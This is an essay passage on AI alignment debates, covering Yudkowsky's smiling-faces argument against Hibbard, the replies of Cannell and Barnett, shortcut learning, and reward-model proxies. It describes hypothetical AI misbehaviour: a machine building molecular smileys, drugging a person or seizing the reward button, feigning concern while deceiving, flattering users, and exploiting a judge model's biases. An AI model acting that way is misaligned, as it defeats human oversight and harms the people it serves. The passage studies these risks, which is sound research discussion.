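| Action | Happy people | Objects a fixed recogniser accepts as smiles |
|---|---|---|
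| Tell a joke | 1 | 1 |
| Build molecular smileys | 0 | 1,000 |

A machine that maximizes the number of happy people tells the joke, while one that maximizes the number of accepted objects builds the smileys, even though it predicts that nobody will be happy. Both machines have the concept of happiness, but only the first uses it to choose what to do. Better predictions make the numbers in the table more accurate, but they don't change which column the machine maximizes.

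Yudkowsky relies on this distinction in his 2024 comment, and compares it to the philosopher David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". He says he always expected superintelligent machines to know what people want, and that his argument is about whether it is easy to make them care. The comment appears under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his 2007 story about a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. When the user wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, the device may grant the wish without saving her. Yudkowsky's point was that the wish itself has to contain a lot of information, regardless of what the device knows.

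Some critics think this misdescribes what Yudkowsky wrote about Hibbard. Jacob Cannell, another LessWrong writer, pointed out that Hibbard's machine gets its goal from the recogniser, so saying the machine will know what people want but won't care does not address whether the recogniser learns happiness. Cannell read Yudkowsky as claiming that the recogniser would learn something superficial instead, and thought the success of deep learning with complicated concepts counted against that claim. He was not optimistic about Hibbard's plan as written, but thought networks might now learn a reasonable approximation of what people want.

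The 2008 text supports much of Cannell's reading. Yudkowsky writes that the "real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning communicating where a concept like "good" begins and ends. But in the comments under the same post, he also says that an unfriendly machine would have very accurate models of human moral reasoning and would use them to manipulate people. The two statements are consistent if the difficulty is getting such a concept into the machine's goals, rather than into its knowledge of the world.

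One of Cannell's opponents in the discussion accepted that Yudkowsky, like most people, had been surprised by how well the AI systems of 2022 learned complicated human concepts while still being bad at many other tasks. But he thought the argument still held because it depends on timing. A machine has to understand what people mean by "good" while people can still change its goals, and he expected that understanding to come too late.

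Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that the distinction between knowing and caring leaves out a function that tells people openly how good an outcome is. He thinks people would benefit from such a function because a machine that understands human values might still lie or say nothing. Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values, but he collects passages in which MIRI researchers describe producing such a function as hard. In a 2017 talk, for instance, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI.

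According to Barnett, GPT-4 already judged outcomes almost as well as an average person and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He concludes that specifying human values is easier than MIRI had suggested, but he leaves open how to make a machine care about them. He quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

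Yudkowsky replied that even a perfect function has to exist physically. If it consists of a person pressing a button, a powerful machine may find that drugging the person or seizing the button works just as well. Barnett expects people to keep control of the judging, partly because checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one, and partly because tools that have no goals of their own can help them check.

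The experiments with current models suggest a more ordinary weakness in Barnett's proposal. A model can be as accurate as people on average and still make different mistakes. Vision-language models often report the usual number of legs when shown an animal with more or fewer, and reward models can favour answers for being long. A language model used to judge outcomes could have similar biases, and another system trained to get high scores from it would learn to exploit them.

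Barnett and others also emphasise that language models usually do what people want, as well as knowing what it is. This is evidence about motivation, or at least about behaviour, and the distinction between knowing and caring doesn't explain it away. There are exceptions. A reply to Yudkowsky mentions that language models asked for a poem without rhymes tended to write one that rhymed, although they may have known that the user didn't want this.

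Small networks show a similar separation between the concepts they have and what they do. Last-layer retraining worked on Waterbirds, which is encouraging evidence that a concept a model already has can be connected to its behavior. But the researchers knew which concept they were looking for and had pictures they could use to check whether the correction had worked.

Another reply to Yudkowsky notes that models now understand human values before they are powerful enough to be dangerous, so developers can make that understanding a target of training. It adds that several internal mechanisms, including real concern and deception, could produce the same good behaviour. This is the underdetermination claim applied to motives, since more than one motive fits good behaviour in training.

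### Happiness and what looks like happiness

Cannell separated two questions about Hibbard's plan: whether a machine could learn a stable concept of human happiness, and whether people should want it to pursue happiness. Cannell's opponent argued that the plan fails earlier, because a machine that learns accurately would learn a different concept, "things that look happy to humans".

Suppose people label thousands of recordings as happy or unhappy and get about 5% wrong. A program that detected happiness perfectly would match about 95% of the labels, while one that had learned how the labellers judge, including what misleads them, could match all the labels. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the second program. If the labellers' mistakes follow a pattern, more data and a larger network would only help the program predict them.

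This argument for the proxy claim does not depend on shortcut learning, and the evidence that faces are an unreliable guide to emotion makes it more plausible. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is a possible real-world example, since many users seem to have liked a model that flattered them. But current training does not show that a machine would go to the extremes Yudkowsky described.

Cannell replied that people predict what others want fairly well by imagining themselves in their place, so a machine might also be able to learn a usable concept. He would also rather have AI increase people's ability to choose their own future, which he thinks is simpler to define than happiness. Grace's point about the range of human values also applies here. If an approximate concept is good enough, a machine could share some of its labellers' mistakes without causing disaster, as ordinary people do. The reply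 assumes that the machine does not seek out situations where the labellers would be wrong.

### Three differences from the documented cases

Documented shortcuts offer only limited support for the smiling-faces argument. Most involve a simple cue that people can name, such as snow, a watermark or a repeated word, and everyone agrees that it is irrelevant once someone points it out. Yudkowsky was also concerned with borderline cases in which the right answer depends on what people value. He noted that someone classifying artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, though she is only paint. In a 2008 comment, he asked whether the smile of a person with half their face burned off would count. A machine may detect that such a smile is unusual but be unable to predict how people would want it classified.

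Part of the reply is that researchers mostly find cues they can name because those are the easiest to find. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied are invisible to people, and nobody looking at a photograph notices its compression settings. A simple cue could also produce the molecular smiley, if a recogniser responded to a curve below two spots. The documented cases are therefore relevant to that example, but they help little with the burned face or Terri Schiavo.

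Another difference is that many shortcuts arose because a cue rarely or never varied in training. An obvious remedy is to vary the cue. This worked better for the coin in CoinRun than for the birds in Waterbirds, but the documented failures may still reflect narrow training sets more than a problem with learning from examples in general.

Yudkowsky would answer that some things cannot vary in training because they don't exist yet. Every smile in a present-day collection comes from a world without molecular factories, and he described the training data as a "shallow" projection of a much larger space of possibilities. Developers can draw or describe some of the missing cases, which is easier now than it was in 2008, but they still have to think of what to vary. Any collection has an enormous number of features that happen to be constant, and although most will never matter, nobody knows in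 advance which ones will.

Finally, a classifier's error is not a goal. If a photo program mistakes a drawing for a smile, it gives one wrong label and does nothing to produce more drawings. In Hibbard's 2001 design, engineers use the classifier to define the machine's goal, so the classifier's errors become errors in that goal. The case of language models trained with a reward model is less clear. The reward changes the model during training, but the trained model doesn't necessarily try to get more reward. Turner has long argued that it probably doesn't try to, and other commenters compare such models to animals, which have the habits that evolution gave them but don't deliberately try to have as many descendants as possible.

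If this is right, a mistake in a reward model would mainly affect behaviour that came up in training, and would not become a goal that the finished model pursues by every possible means. The coin experiment supports the idea that a reward and a learned goal can differ, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because the agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The classifier experiments can't show what goal, if any, a trained agent will have.

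Grace also questions whether useful machines need to pursue goals single-mindedly. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It would usually tidy the house, but it would not invent strange new ways to do so. If its concept of tidiness were slightly wrong, it would put some things in the wrong place. Owners have a reason to prefer machines like this one if single-minded machines cause them trouble. Grace concedes that this incentive is incomplete because some of the harm would fall on other people. Belrose is sceptical of many arguments about AI's goals but does not deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.
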